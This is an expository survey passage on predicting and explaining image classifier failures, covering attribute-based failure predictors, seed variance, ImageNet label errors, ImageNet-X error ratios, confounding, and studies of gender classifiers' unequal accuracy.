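Bansal and colleagues tried to predict single failures from many attributes at once. They used 2,400 photographs of 60 celebrities, with 73 attributes such as hair colour and a pointy nose, and 1,887 photographs of 37 animal species, with 85 attributes. For each collection they trained a classifier to name the person or species. They then searched its mistakes for patterns:

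1. Sort the misclassified images into clusters with similar attributes, using a standard method called k-means.
2. For each cluster, fit a logistic regression that separates its images from the correctly classified ones. This gives each image a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−w·x)), where x is its row of attributes (1 for present, −1 for absent) and w holds the weights. As in Lasso, a penalty makes most of the weights zero.
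3. Give more influence to the selected attributes that most images in the cluster share.
4. Move each misclassified image to the cluster whose regression scores it highest, and repeat from step 2 until the clusters stop changing. This took 3.6 rounds on average.

The attributes with non-zero weights describe the cluster. For example, one cluster of animal mistakes had the description "is slow, and does not have paws". A specification sheet lists these descriptions, typically for about ten clusters with seven attributes each.

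Two measures show how well a sheet predicts failures. Precision is the share of flagged images that are failures, and recall is the share of failures that the sheet flags. The rule "fog means failure" has a recall of 94% and a precision of 34%. The team generated about 71,000 sheets with different settings and, for each of 21 levels of recall, kept the one with the best precision on a separate set of images. The area under the resulting curve summarises precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing scores about the failure rate, which was high here, at 45% for the celebrities and 60% for the animals.

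| Basis of the prediction | Celebrities | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| One sheet, with the annotated attributes | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| The classifier's own uncertainty | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 21 sheets and the classifier's uncertainty | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The readable sheets beat random guessing by 0.10 in both collections. The classifier's own uncertainty, measured by how evenly it spreads its probabilities over the classes, did better than a single sheet. Bansal and colleagues report that their automatic method significantly outperforms this uncertainty, but the method uses the uncertainty as an input, and on animals the two scores are the same. On celebrities, adding the sheets to the uncertainty did improve the score. A set of 2,000 decision trees, trained to predict failures from the classifier's own input features, scored only 0.64.

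These classifiers were also a more favourable test of attribute explanations than most would be. Their inputs were the outputs of attribute predictors, programs that estimate from a photograph whether the hair is blond or the animal has hooves. They always gave the same answer for two photographs with the same attribute scores, so their mistakes had to depend on the scores in some way. A network that takes pixels as input can give different answers for two such photographs. If readable attributes predict single failures only moderately well for a classifier built from attributes, there is little reason to expect them to do better for other classifiers.

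The annotations were also coarse. Workers annotated each celebrity, apparently with one list for all 40 photographs, and a description such as "is slow" applies to a whole species, whatever the photograph. Such annotations can help identify people or animals that the classifier often confuses, but they can't distinguish a good photograph of Nicolas Cage from a bad one.

The test images also contained the non-systematic mistakes that Bansal and colleagues had set aside. This is probably one reason even a user who reads every attribute correctly is far from perfect at predicting failures.

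The team also asked lay workers to judge whether images matched the descriptions of 24 clusters from each collection. The majority vote of ten workers was right 85% of the time for celebrities and 74% for animals, compared with 50% by chance, so the descriptions are fairly easy to apply. This test measures only readability, because the workers did not predict whether the classifier would fail.

### Predictors that read the image

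A failure predictor can also use the image itself. *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) presents one called ALERT, which computes 14 general image features, such as colour, texture and edge directions, and learns from past results which features go with poor performance. ALERT doesn't run the system whose failures it predicts, so it can reject a bad image before any computationally intensive processing.

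The team tested ALERT mostly on systems other than classifiers, including ones that outline the objects in a scene or estimate the orientation of a room. ALERT predicted their failures clearly better than chance. The tested system's own confidence was often a better predictor, and the sum of the two scores was better than either alone. ALERT gives an image a score but no description of the problem, although people can look at the flagged images and guess why they might fail. Many of the images flagged for a ground robot had strong shadows or bad exposure.

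Zhang and colleagues also gave each system 1 point for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, and reported that ALERT could raise the total as much as sevenfold. A gain that large doesn't fit their stated set-up, in which 65% of the images count as correctly processed. A system that always answered would average 0.475 points per image, and one with perfect warnings would average only 0.65.

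Being able to predict a classifier's failures doesn't always mean that one could train a better classifier. In a two-way task, a predictor that is more than 50% sure of a mistake could simply reverse the answer. But Zhang and colleagues argue that a warning often means only that an answer is unreliable, as when a classifier has to find red objects in a black-and-white photograph. With many possible answers, knowing that one is wrong does little to identify the right one. Classifiers are also trained to give correct labels, but not explicitly to make their confidence match the chance of being correct.

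*DECIDER* (Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues, 2024) uses attributes to predict which images a classifier will get wrong. It uses the language model GPT-3 to list visible attributes of each class, such as whiskers and pointy ears for a cat. It then trains a second network that shares the classifier's early layers but compares the image with these attribute descriptions, using CLIP's method of matching images to text. When the two networks disagree strongly, DECIDER predicts a failure.

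The team measured success with the Matthews correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between "flagged" and "failed" when both are recorded as 0 or 1. Its square is the share of the variance in individual errors that the flag explains. For the foggy images the correlation is 0.42, so the flag explains the 17% calculated above.

| Test images | Best existing method | DECIDER | Variance explained by DECIDER |
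|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 28% |
| CIFAR-100 with blur, noise and similar damage | 0.38 | 0.40 | 16% |
| Waterbirds (background misleading in training) | 0.28 | 0.46 | 21% |
| Cats and dogs (too few cats in training) | 0.34 | 0.55 | 31% |

DECIDER gained little on ordinary and damaged photographs and a lot where the training data had a known bias. This makes sense, because a network tied to descriptions of whiskers and ears is less likely to repeat a classifier's reliance on the background. Still, the flag leaves at least 69% of the variance unexplained in every test. (A graded score would explain somewhat more than a yes-or-no flag.)

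To explain a failure, DECIDER lowers the weights of individual attributes until the second network gives the same answer as the classifier. When the classifier labeled a cat as a dog, DECIDER had to lower the weight of "thin whiskers" to match that answer. Subramanyam and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the classifier relied too little on the whiskers. The inference is weak because lowering the weight shows only how to make one network reproduce another's mistake, and the team supports the inference with selected examples.

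The quality of the attribute list matters too. On Waterbirds, adding five irrelevant attributes per class lowered the correlation from 0.45 to 0.34, and removing five useful ones lowered it to 0.33. Both were still higher than the best existing method's 0.28.

Newer predictors mostly try to improve on the classifier's confidence. A network converts an image into a list of numbers, called features, and computes the class probabilities from them. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, explain that the features can change in many ways that leave the highest probability almost unchanged, so a strange image can get the same 0.99 as an ordinary one. Their detector, CANARY, removes the main directions in which features vary, measures the distance from the remainder to the nearest examples in each class, and combines this distance with the highest probability.

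Shin and Kim also found that many other feature-based detectors add little, because the classifier's probability already reflects the separation between classes that they measure. CANARY helps most where the classifier's confidence predicts failures poorly. But a distance in feature space shows only that an image is unusual, not whether fog, a rear view or something else is responsible.

Whether an image fails also depends on the labels the classifier has to choose from. A picture of a wolf is easier to classify when the alternatives are cars than when they are huskies, though the picture's attributes are the same in both cases. *ViLU* (2025) describes a trained predictor of CLIP's classification mistakes. On 13 collections with fixed classes, trained predictors detected mistakes better than simple confidence did. On large collections of captioned images, where the candidate texts vary, an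 earlier trained predictor called LVU did no better than simple confidence, probably because it judged the image without considering the candidate texts. The correct label may also be missing from the list. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) proposes scoring classifiers jointly on detecting such images and on detecting their ordinary mistakes.

Some newer work tries to make failure predictions readable again. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) checks for several concepts, such as humps or a shaggy coat, instead of only checking whether the image shows a camel. High confidence in concepts from unrelated classes suggests a failure, and a person can see which concepts conflict. *FailSAE* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It sorts images into four categories: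 correct answers, and mistakes on ordinary images, corrupted images, or images altered to fool the network. These categories are readable but much coarser than "a blue dog from the rear".

### How much depends on the random seed

No description of an image, however detailed, can fully predict whether a network will misclassify it, because training involves chance. The starting weights, the order of the images and the random changes made to the images during training differ from run to run, so two networks trained in the same way make different mistakes.

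Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained the same small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the random seed. The networks classified 94.42% of the 10,000 test images correctly on average, but only 36.2% of the networks got image 776 right, and 60.7% got image 796 right. A description of image 776 therefore cannot settle whether a newly trained network will get it right.

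The mistakes on the two images are also unrelated. If they are independent, 21.97% of the networks (0.362 × 0.607) should get both images right, and 21.83% did. Among all pairs of test images, Jordan found only five that departed from independence by more than 2%.

Jordan's figures also show how much of the variation in errors belongs to the image and how much to the seed. Let ε_i be the share of networks that get image i wrong. For that image, the variance of the error from one network to another is ε_i(1 − ε_i). If errors are independent, the variance of a network's accuracy over n test images is

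(1/n²) × [ε₁(1 − ε₁) + … + ε_n(1 − ε_n)]

which is the average within-image variance divided by n. Jordan calculated the standard deviation of the accuracy from this formula as 0.145 percentage points, very close to the 0.149 points measured. Working backwards gives

average within-image variance = 10,000 × 0.00145² ≈ 0.021

The overall error rate is 5.58%, so the total variance over all images and networks is

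0.0558 × 0.9442 ≈ 0.053

The difference, 0.032, is the variation between images in how often networks misclassify them. About 60% of the variance in errors therefore comes from the image and 40% from the seed. Someone who knew everything about every image, but not which of the 60,000 networks was in use, could explain at most 60% of the variance. An attribute model uses only a few facts about each image, so it must explain less.

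The split varies with the task. For two classes, Jordan proves that the within-image variance is about half the error rate if the networks are calibrated, meaning for instance that of the images 30–40% of the networks call "cat", 30–40% are cats. At an error rate of 5%, that is 0.025 out of a total variance of 0.0475, so the seed accounts for 53% of the variance. The formula closely matched the results on 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10.

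Once a network is trained, its weights are fixed and the same pixels always produce the same answer, so each of the 60,000 networks fails on a definite set of images. The 40% reflects differences between networks, which is why a predictor that uses a network's own confidence or features can exceed the 60% limit.

An attribute model fitted to one particular network could in principle do the same, but attributes would help little because the errors are independent. If some seeds produced networks that were bad at rear views, mistakes on different rear views would tend to occur together, but Jordan found almost no pairs of images whose errors did. On ordinary test images, the mistakes specific to one seed seem to be isolated, so they don't form groups that people could describe.

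This is less true of unusual images. Jordan also trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated how much their true accuracy varies, after removing the noise from a limited test set. The standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs but 0.257 on sketches of the same classes. On the sketches, the seed affects a whole group of images at once. Tests with blue dogs and snowy forests also use unusual images, so failure rates measured on one network may not hold exactly after retraining.

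Networks with nearly equal accuracy can differ greatly in provable robustness. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.057 percentage points, partly because the team stopped training each network once it reached 99.4%. The team then tried to prove, for 100 images per network, that no tiny change to the pixels could alter the answer. They succeeded for 54% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 29 points between networks. Knowing that a digit is clearly written would therefore reveal little about how close a particular network is to misreading it.

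### When the label is at fault

The pixels determine a fixed network's answer, but whether that answer counts as a failure also depends on the recorded label. Volkov and colleagues note that an ImageNet label typically came from the search query that found the photograph, and that it often does not name the most prominent object. If a photograph shows a desk, a keyboard and a mouse, the pixels alone cannot show which of the three is the recorded label.

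Other labels are wrong or arbitrary in ways that attributes such as weather and viewpoint would not capture. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) gives examples from ImageNet, including a digital watch labelled "stopwatch" and an agaric labelled with the broader class "mushroom". Another photograph is labelled "screen", although "monitor" would fit about as well, so a classifier that answers "monitor" has made no visual mistake.

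Such cases make up a large part of the recorded failures. Guo found a wrong label on 28% of the images that a single ResNet-50 misclassified, and the share was higher among images that all 66 classifiers missed. Guo also cites an earlier manual review that judged roughly half of top ImageNet models' remaining mistakes not to be genuine. The share depends on who relabels the images. For 14% of ImageNet's test photographs, two independent relabellings disagree about whether the original label is right.

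The accuracies that Volkov and colleagues published for the classifier EVA-02 imply that it missed the original label on about 4,170 of the 48,114 images that contain an ImageNet object. In about 1,400 of these cases the original label was wrong and EVA-02 was right, so at least a third of its recorded failures were correct answers. Its accuracy still stayed at 91% after relabelling, because on at least 1,370 other images it had given the same wrong answer as the original label. It had presumably learned some of these errors from training photographs with similar labels. Relabelling therefore hardly changes the number of failures but replaces a large part of them, so an attribute model fitted to the original record would have counted many correct answers as failures and missed many real errors.

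Wrong labels can also make a failure predictor seem better than it is. Guo ranked the images by the average probability that the 66 classifiers gave to the recorded label. Of the 1,892 images with the lowest averages, 58% had a wrong label. Predictors that use the classifier's confidence may likewise get part of their score from photographs that the classifier is unsure about and the annotators also found difficult.

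The problem is smaller for the 60% limit calculated from CIFAR-10. About 50 people labeled each test image, and their most common choice differs from the recorded label for only 0.8% of the images. For classifiers about as accurate as Jordan's, Guo found wrong labels on 5.0–6.5% of the misclassified images.

Some images are still hard to classify after their labels are checked. Guo collected 5,735 ImageNet photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and tested 36 other classifiers on them. These were right 22% of the time, and about half of their errors were on photographs with wrong labels. For 444 of the photographs, both relabellings agree that the image shows only the class on its label. The 36 classifiers were right 44% of the time on those.

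## Error patterns in annotated photographs

For *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) had people annotate all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's test set, then looked for attributes that are unusually common among the errors of about 2,200 models.

### Annotation by comparison

The annotators saw each photograph next to three "prototypes" from the same class, because it is hard to judge from one photograph whether, for example, a dog's pose is unusual. The prototypes were the photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the highest probability. The annotators ticked any differences they noticed from a list of sixteen: pose (including the object's place in the frame), partial view, object blocking, person blocking, multiple objects, smaller, larger, brighter, darker, background, colour, shape, texture, pattern, style (such as a sketch) and subcategory (a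 different type or breed within the class). One trained annotator handled each photograph, and also wrote a short description and a one-word summary of the main difference.

The annotations describe how a photograph differs from three prototypes, which are photographs that a ResNet-50 classified easily. "Smaller", for example, means smaller than in the prototypes. Such prototypes are easy for other classifiers too. On average, 115 models more accurate than the ResNet-50 classified 99.4% of them correctly.

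Nearly every photograph differs from them in some way. Annotators ticked pose for 39,862 photographs (80%) and background for 35,467 (71%). To find the main difference in each photograph, the team used a language model to compare the annotator's description with the ticked attributes, and kept the closest match as the "top factor". Counting only top factors reduced subcategory from 3,606 photographs to 586, and multiple objects from 1,837 to 41. The top factor counts add up to 46,027, so 3,973 of the 50,000 photographs are missing.

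The team also annotated 12,000 training photographs and concluded that the attributes are distributed similarly in the training and test photographs. The counts don't support this for pattern, which annotators ticked for 57% of the training photographs and 31% of the test photographs. Either the two sets differ, or the annotators ticked pattern more readily in one round than in the other.

### The error ratio

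For each attribute, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues calculate an error ratio. Suppose a model makes E errors on N photographs, and n of the photographs have the attribute, including e of the errors. Then

error ratio = (e/n) / (E/N) = (e/E) / (n/N)

The first form divides the model's failure rate on photographs with the attribute by its overall failure rate. The second divides the attribute's frequency among the errors by its frequency among all photographs. The two forms are always equal, and a ratio of 1 means that the attribute makes no difference to the failure rate.

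The paper's main example is a vision transformer (the same kind of network as the dog classifier) with an accuracy of 84%. Texture, occlusion and subcategory are about twice as common among its errors as overall (error ratios of 2.02 to 2.11). The model fails on 16% of all photographs and on 32–34% of those with one of these main attributes, so it still classifies about two thirds of those correctly.

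Some results are the ratio minus 1, which makes them easy to misread. The paper's appendix lists the same three ratios this way, as +1.02 to +1.11, where 0 means no difference.

The ratio also has a ceiling, because an attribute can't be present in more than 100% of the errors. If 80% of photographs have an attribute, its ratio can't exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25. If the team had used every tick, pose could not have looked like a serious weakness even if it had been present in every error. Counting only one main attribute per photograph lowers pose's share to 30% and raises its ceiling to 3.3.

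A model with a lower error ratio can still fail more often if it is less accurate overall. Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, found lower error ratios for CLIP models than for conventionally trained ones, but warn that the CLIP models are about 18 percentage points less accurate overall. Their conventional networks fail on 14.5% of photographs and one of their CLIP models on 33%. An error ratio of 2 is therefore a failure rate of 29% for the conventional networks, while a ratio of 1.5 is a failure rate of almost 50% for that CLIP model.

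### A high ratio can cover few errors

At an accuracy of 84%, the vision transformer makes about 8,000 errors on the 50,000 photographs. The next table gives estimates of how many of these errors are on photographs with its three weakest attributes, using a failure rate of 33% for each attribute. The last column shows how uncertain a ratio of about 2 is when so few photographs have the attribute.

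| Main attribute | Photographs | Errors | Share of all errors | 95% range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 283 | 93 | 1.2% | 1.7–2.4 |
| Subcategory | 586 | 193 | 2.4% | 1.8–2.3 |
| Object blocking | 80 | 26 | 0.3% | 1.4–2.7 |

Together they cover about 310 errors, or 4% of all errors. Including the 60 photographs in which a person blocks the object hardly changes these figures. About half of the 310 errors would occur anyway, because the model would fail on 16% of the 949 photographs even if they were only as difficult as average. Lowering the error rate on these photographs to the average would eliminate only about 160 errors and raise the model's overall accuracy from 84% to 84.3%.

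The 4% figure depends on counting only main attributes. Annotators ticked the three attributes 4,703 times in all. If the model also failed on a third of those photographs, and none had more than one of the three attributes, these photographs would account for 19–20% of its errors. This estimate is probably too high, since many ticks record minor differences.

Most errors must therefore occur elsewhere. Pose, background, colour and pattern are the main attribute of 41,850 photographs, or 91% of those that have one. Suppose the model is about 84% accurate on photographs with a main attribute, and fails on 34% of those outside these four groups, the failure rate for its worst attribute. The four groups would still contain about 80% of the errors, but their failure rate would be 14% and their joint error ratio 0.89, so the model would count as robust to these four attributes by this measure.

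The ratios are large enough to show that the three weak attributes are harder than average for this model, but there are too few photographs to rank the three attributes against each other. The counts become much smaller when the team splits the results into 17 groups of classes, such as dogs, snakes and vessels. The appendix calls the model robust to brightness in vessels, with a shifted ratio of −1.0, which means it made no errors. But only 45 photographs in the entire set have "brighter" as their main attribute, an average of two to three per group. A model that fails on 16% of photographs would get three in a row right 59% of the time.

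### Models or photographs?

The paper plots results for 209 of the models, and the results are very similar. A model's overall accuracy closely predicts its accuracy on each attribute. Most models do worse than their average on subcategory, texture, object blocking, multiple objects and shape, and better on pose, pattern, background and colour. Larger training sets raise accuracy on all the attributes. Training methods intended to make models more robust hardly change the pattern.

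The models may share these weaknesses because they learned from similar photographs. But they were also tested on the same images, some of which are labelled wrongly. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues checked ImageNet's original labels against a later relabelling, the labels' accuracy dropped on the same attributes as the models' accuracy, and by about as much as for the best models. They call these label errors a potential explanation for the shared weaknesses.

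The method of annotation could easily produce a link between an attribute such as shape and classifier errors. Volkov and colleagues show a photograph labelled "pier" in which the structure is a suspension bridge. An annotator who compared it with three piers might well tick "shape", and a classifier that answered "suspension bridge" would be marked wrong and appear to have trouble with unusual shapes.

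Wrong labels alone could make a model's failure rate on photographs with a given attribute twice its overall rate, a ratio of 2. Guo's figures for a ResNet-50 imply that it fails on about 63% of wrongly labelled photographs and 20% of correctly labelled ones. Suppose a better model fails on 63% and 10%. With 11% of labels wrong, its overall failure rate is 16%, similar to the vision transformer's. If 43% of the photographs with an attribute were wrongly labelled, the model would fail on 33% of them, a ratio of about 2, even if the attribute made no photograph harder to recognise.

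When a photograph shows several objects, a classifier can also be counted wrong for naming one that is there. Among the images that all 66 of Guo's classifiers missed, another 26% have a correct label but show more than one labelled object. In 71% of the images, at least one classifier named a class that was present. The same problem may affect the blocking attributes, since Vishniakov and colleagues note that a model often names the object in front.

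Labels can't explain everything, because models trained on different data have different weaknesses on the same photographs. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 84 CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models. It used only the ten attributes with enough photographs, which left out both kinds of blocking. For a given overall accuracy, the CLIP models did better on six attributes, including texture and shape, and worse on pose and partial view. Among the CLIP models, those trained on the web collection LAION did better on shape, while those trained on another collection, WIT, did better on pose and background. All the models were less accurate on smaller objects, shape and texture than they were overall.

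Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly by varying how strongly they altered the training images of a ResNet-50. Random colour changes lowered the error ratio for colour but raised it for pose, and they concluded that these changes hurt robustness to pose. The ratios alone can't establish this. Because each photograph has only one main attribute, the average of the ratios, weighted by how common each attribute is, is always 1, so if one ratio falls, at least one other must rise. Suppose half the photographs differ in colour and half in pose, and a model fails on 20% of each. If training cuts failures on the colour half to 10%, the overall failure rate falls to 15%, and the ratio for pose rises from 1 to 1.33 even though the model still fails on 20% of the pose half.

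Annotating another set of photographs can show whether models struggle with the same attributes outside ImageNet. In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) applied the same sixteen attributes and the prototype method to about 14,000 photographs of household objects from Dollar Street, a collection from homes around the world. For a CLIP model, texture was 1.88 times as common among errors as it was overall, occlusion 1.76 times and smaller objects 1.73 times. Texture, occlusion and shape were among the worst attributes for the other kinds of model they tested.

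This makes a quirk of ImageNet a less likely explanation, but Dollar Street has label problems of its own. Annotators disputed 18% of the labels. In a second round of only the disputed photographs, nearly half of the judgements again rejected the label, and for sofas 78% did. Sofas are also the paper's most extreme example of a weakness in one class. Among African photographs, texture was 8.2 times as common in the errors as overall. The model may have had trouble with unusual upholstery, or many of those photographs may have shown something people wouldn't call a sofa.

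Gustafson and colleagues provide better evidence that the models themselves partly cause the texture errors. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to rely less on texture. The second network had the correct class among its top five guesses more often, by 0.8 percentage points overall and by 4.1 points on photographs marked with texture that came from low-income homes. Wrong labels can't explain that difference, because both networks were scored against the same labels.

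A high error ratio for texture doesn't prove that a model relies on texture, although Vishniakov and colleagues suggest that it indicates such reliance. *ImageNet-X* gives a sheared sheep as an example of unusual texture, but shearing also changes a sheep's outline. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) reports that 88% of ImageNet classes depended more on local shape than on texture when researchers suppressed one kind of information at a time.

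### Whether sixteen attributes are enough

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues checked their list of sixteen attributes against the one-word summaries. They report that the twenty most common words all fit the list, although the paper prints only nineteen of them. The words include "close-up", "top-view", "grass", "black" and "facing-left".

This is reasonable evidence that the list covers the differences annotators notice most often, but weak evidence about errors. Nearly all the words describe pose, background, colour or pattern, which the models handle relatively well, and none describes texture, subcategory, shape or an object blocking the view. If the team had built its list from the twenty most common words, it could have missed the attributes with the highest error ratios.

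A rare cause of failure could go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose 250 of the 50,000 photographs had some property that always made the vision transformer fail. They would account for about 3% of its errors, nearly as many as texture, subcategory and object blocking combined. But with only one photograph in 200 having the property, its name would be unlikely to reach the top twenty. The annotators also wrote their summaries just after going through the sixteen options, which may have encouraged them to repeat the same ideas. The check also can't detect a cause that people don't notice.

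### Current models

The closest recent counterpart to *ImageNet-X* is the relabelling by Volkov and colleagues, who marked several attributes while correcting the labels. These include renditions such as toys and drawings, "crowd" (five or more objects of one class), "reflection" (an object seen in a mirror or water) and "text" (an object that people can identify only by reading something in the picture). The table shows error ratios calculated from their accuracies on 31,448 photographs that each show a single class. The accuracies use the new labels, so the old labelling errors no longer distort the results.

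| Model | Overall failure rate | Crowd (1,931 images) | Reflection (228) | Rendition (410) | Text (284) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 11% | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.87 | 1.60 |
| DINOv3 | 11% | 0.77 | 0.95 | 1.66 | 0.89 |
| EVA-02 | 8% | 0.70 | 0.83 | 1.50 | 0.54 |
| SigLIP2 | 11% | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.39 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 0.57 |

Renditions are harder than average for all five models, but the difference for GPT-5.4 is small enough to be chance. GPT-5.4 still fails on more renditions than EfficientNetV2 does, so its low ratio doesn't make it the best choice for them. Results vary most for text, which can be a strength of one model and a weakness of another even with corrected labels. SigLIP2, which learned from images paired with text, fails a third as often as usual when it can use the writing in the picture, while EfficientNetV2 fails more often than usual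 on such pictures.

These attributes again cover few errors. For each model in the table, 90–92% of the errors are on photographs with none of the marked attributes.

Some of the weaknesses seen in the photographs also appear in tests that systematically vary attributes. *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?* (2025) reports that accuracy on generated images was generally lowest for texture, style and viewpoint. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that changes in scale and viewpoint lowered CLIP's accuracy much more than changes in background did.

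Viewpoint is a form of pose, which models seem to handle well in *ImageNet-X*. But *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (2022), an earlier controlled test, reports that one CLIP model's accuracy fell from 31.9% to 15.9% when the objects' pose varied. The results likely differ because annotators ticked pose for 80% of ImageNet's photographs, most of which probably show the object in a fairly ordinary position. A ratio below 1 for pose is therefore weak evidence of how models handle an overturned car or a chair seen from underneath.

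Occlusion also remains difficult, at least for related tasks. *PoseBench* (Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian, 2026) tested whether the features of 31 pretrained networks reveal an object's orientation. Correcting the networks' matches using known relations between poses improved the results in 72% of cases when the object was mostly visible, but in only 53% when it was mostly hidden.

There is less evidence about photographic attributes for the newest vision-language models. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests them on visual tasks that people find easy, and the best overall score was 65.6% with three attempts per task. GPT-6-Astra scored 83.4% on telling fine details apart but only 66.7% on recognising what things are. These scores are grouped by type of task rather than by photographic attribute, so we can't tell from them whether an unusual texture or a partly hidden object is still twice as common among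 the failures.

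## When an attribute is a cause and when it only accompanies one

Error ratios in annotated photographs show which attributes accompany failures, but not whether changing an attribute would change the failure rate. The attribute may just tend to occur with whatever makes the classifier fail.

Suppose a camera's lens is sometimes dirty. A classifier fails on 40% of the images from a dirty lens and 2% of those from a clean one, and fog has no effect on it. But the lens is dirty in 80% of the foggy images and only 10% of the clear ones. With 1,000 foggy images and 1,000 clear ones, the failures are as follows.

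| Lens | Foggy images | Clear images |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty | 320 of 800 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Clean | 4 of 200 (2%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| Both | 324 of 1,000 (32.4%) | 58 of 1,000 (5.8%) |

Dirt is a confounder here because it causes failures and tends to occur together with fog, which makes fog appear responsible. An attribute model that uses only the weather would correctly predict failure rates of 32.4% with fog and 5.8% without it, so fog would look like a serious weakness. Removing the fog from every image but leaving the dirt would still leave 324 failures, whereas cleaning the lens would reduce them to 20.

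If someone has recorded the state of the lens, we can compare foggy and clear images with the same lens, and the difference disappears. If nobody has, we need to intervene by changing only the fog in an image and seeing whether the classifier's output changes.

Whether an attribute counts as a cause also depends on what we change. If damp air makes dirt stick to the lens, fog is an indirect cause of failure, and keeping the car in the garage on foggy days would help. Editing the fog in finished images could not show this effect, because the dirt is already in them.

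### The dispute over gender classifiers

Researchers have tried both approaches on programs that label a face "male" or "female". Buolamwini and Gebru (*Gender Shades*, 2018) tested three commercial systems on official portraits of 1,270 politicians from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the team classed types I–III as lighter and IV–VI as darker. All three systems failed most often on darker-skinned women.

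| System (2017) | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

(The paper defines these figures as one minus the positive predictive value, which would make them the share of a system's "female" or "male" answers that are wrong. The totals add up only if they are the share of each group that the system misclassified.)

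About 97% of the darker-skinned politicians in these portraits sat in African parliaments, so anything that differs between the African and European portraits also tends to differ between darker and lighter skin. Image quality was one possible cause of the failures, since the European portraits tended to have higher resolution. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using the 437 South African portraits, which were of good quality and included both skin groups. Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this subset and no one else in it. The subset includes only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so their true failure rate could be as high as 10%, still far below 23.8%.

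This makes image quality an unlikely explanation, but hairstyle, makeup and face shape remain possible ones. Buolamwini and Gebru caution that darker skin may only accompany facial geometry or ways of displaying gender that were rare in the training data.

### Changing the skin and hiding the hair

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) tested skin tone by intervention in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*. Most of the team worked at IBM, which made one of the three systems. They assembled a similar set of 1,204 portraits, on which IBM's newer classifier failed for 17.5% of darker-skinned women and 1.5% of lighter-skinned women.

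The team first separated each pixel's brightness from its colour. Skin pixels had nearly the same colour values in all the portraits and differed mainly in brightness, so the team could make skin lighter or darker by changing brightness alone. One method added a constant to the brightness. As written in the paper, the formula applies to every pixel, so it would also brighten the hair and background. The other method, optimal transport, gave the skin the whole range of brightness values found in another person's portrait. This looked more natural but took much longer, so the team used only ten target portraits.

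Most scores hardly changed. After lightening, the classifier went from wrong to correct on 5 of 212 darker-skinned women with the simple method and on 9 with optimal transport. After darkening, it went from correct to wrong on none of 296 lighter-skinned women with the simple method and on 2 with optimal transport. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type has a minimal effect.

Lightening the skin changed the classification of nine of the 212 women, about 37 of whom the classifier had originally misclassified. If all nine changes were corrections, lightening removed about a quarter of the errors and lowered the failure rate from 17.5% to about 13%. With optimal transport, the average score also shifted towards "female", with a 95% interval of 0.003 to 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment therefore shows that skin tone explains little of the gap with lighter-skinned women,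 whom the classifier misclassified 1.5% of the time, but not that skin tone has no effect.

The team then examined hair length, because 29 of the darker-skinned women the classifier misclassified had short hair. They labelled all the women's hair as short or long and found these failure rates.

| Hair | Darker women | Lighter women |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 10% |
| Long | 8% | 0.5% |

Short hair was also more common among the darker-skinned women (72% compared with 46%). These figures give overall failure rates of 20.2% for darker-skinned women (0.72 × 25 + 0.28 × 8) and 4.9% for lighter-skinned women. If only 46% of the darker-skinned women had short hair, their rate would be 15.8% (0.46 × 25 + 0.54 × 8). The difference in hair length therefore accounts for less than a third of the gap, and the rest remains among women with hair of the same length.

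This estimate is rough because the published figures are inconsistent. A classifier that fails on 10% of the short-haired lighter women must fail on at least 4.6% of all lighter women, but the paper gives 1.5% elsewhere.

The image generators of 2018 couldn't change hairstyles convincingly, so Muthukumar and colleagues cropped the hair out of the portraits. IBM's classifier didn't accept such small crops, so they trained new classifiers on features from two other networks. One classifier failed on 33.7% of darker-skinned women and 19.4% of lighter-skinned women. The other, at its better setting, failed on 17.5% and 2.4%. Because a gap remained with the hair removed, the team concluded that hair length was not the cause either.

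This shows that a gap can arise without hair in the images. But it doesn't show whether IBM's original classifier, which was given images with hair, used the hair. A classifier trained only on images without hair must rely on the face, and may misclassify darker-skinned women's faces for reasons that matter less when hair is visible.

### Generating matched faces

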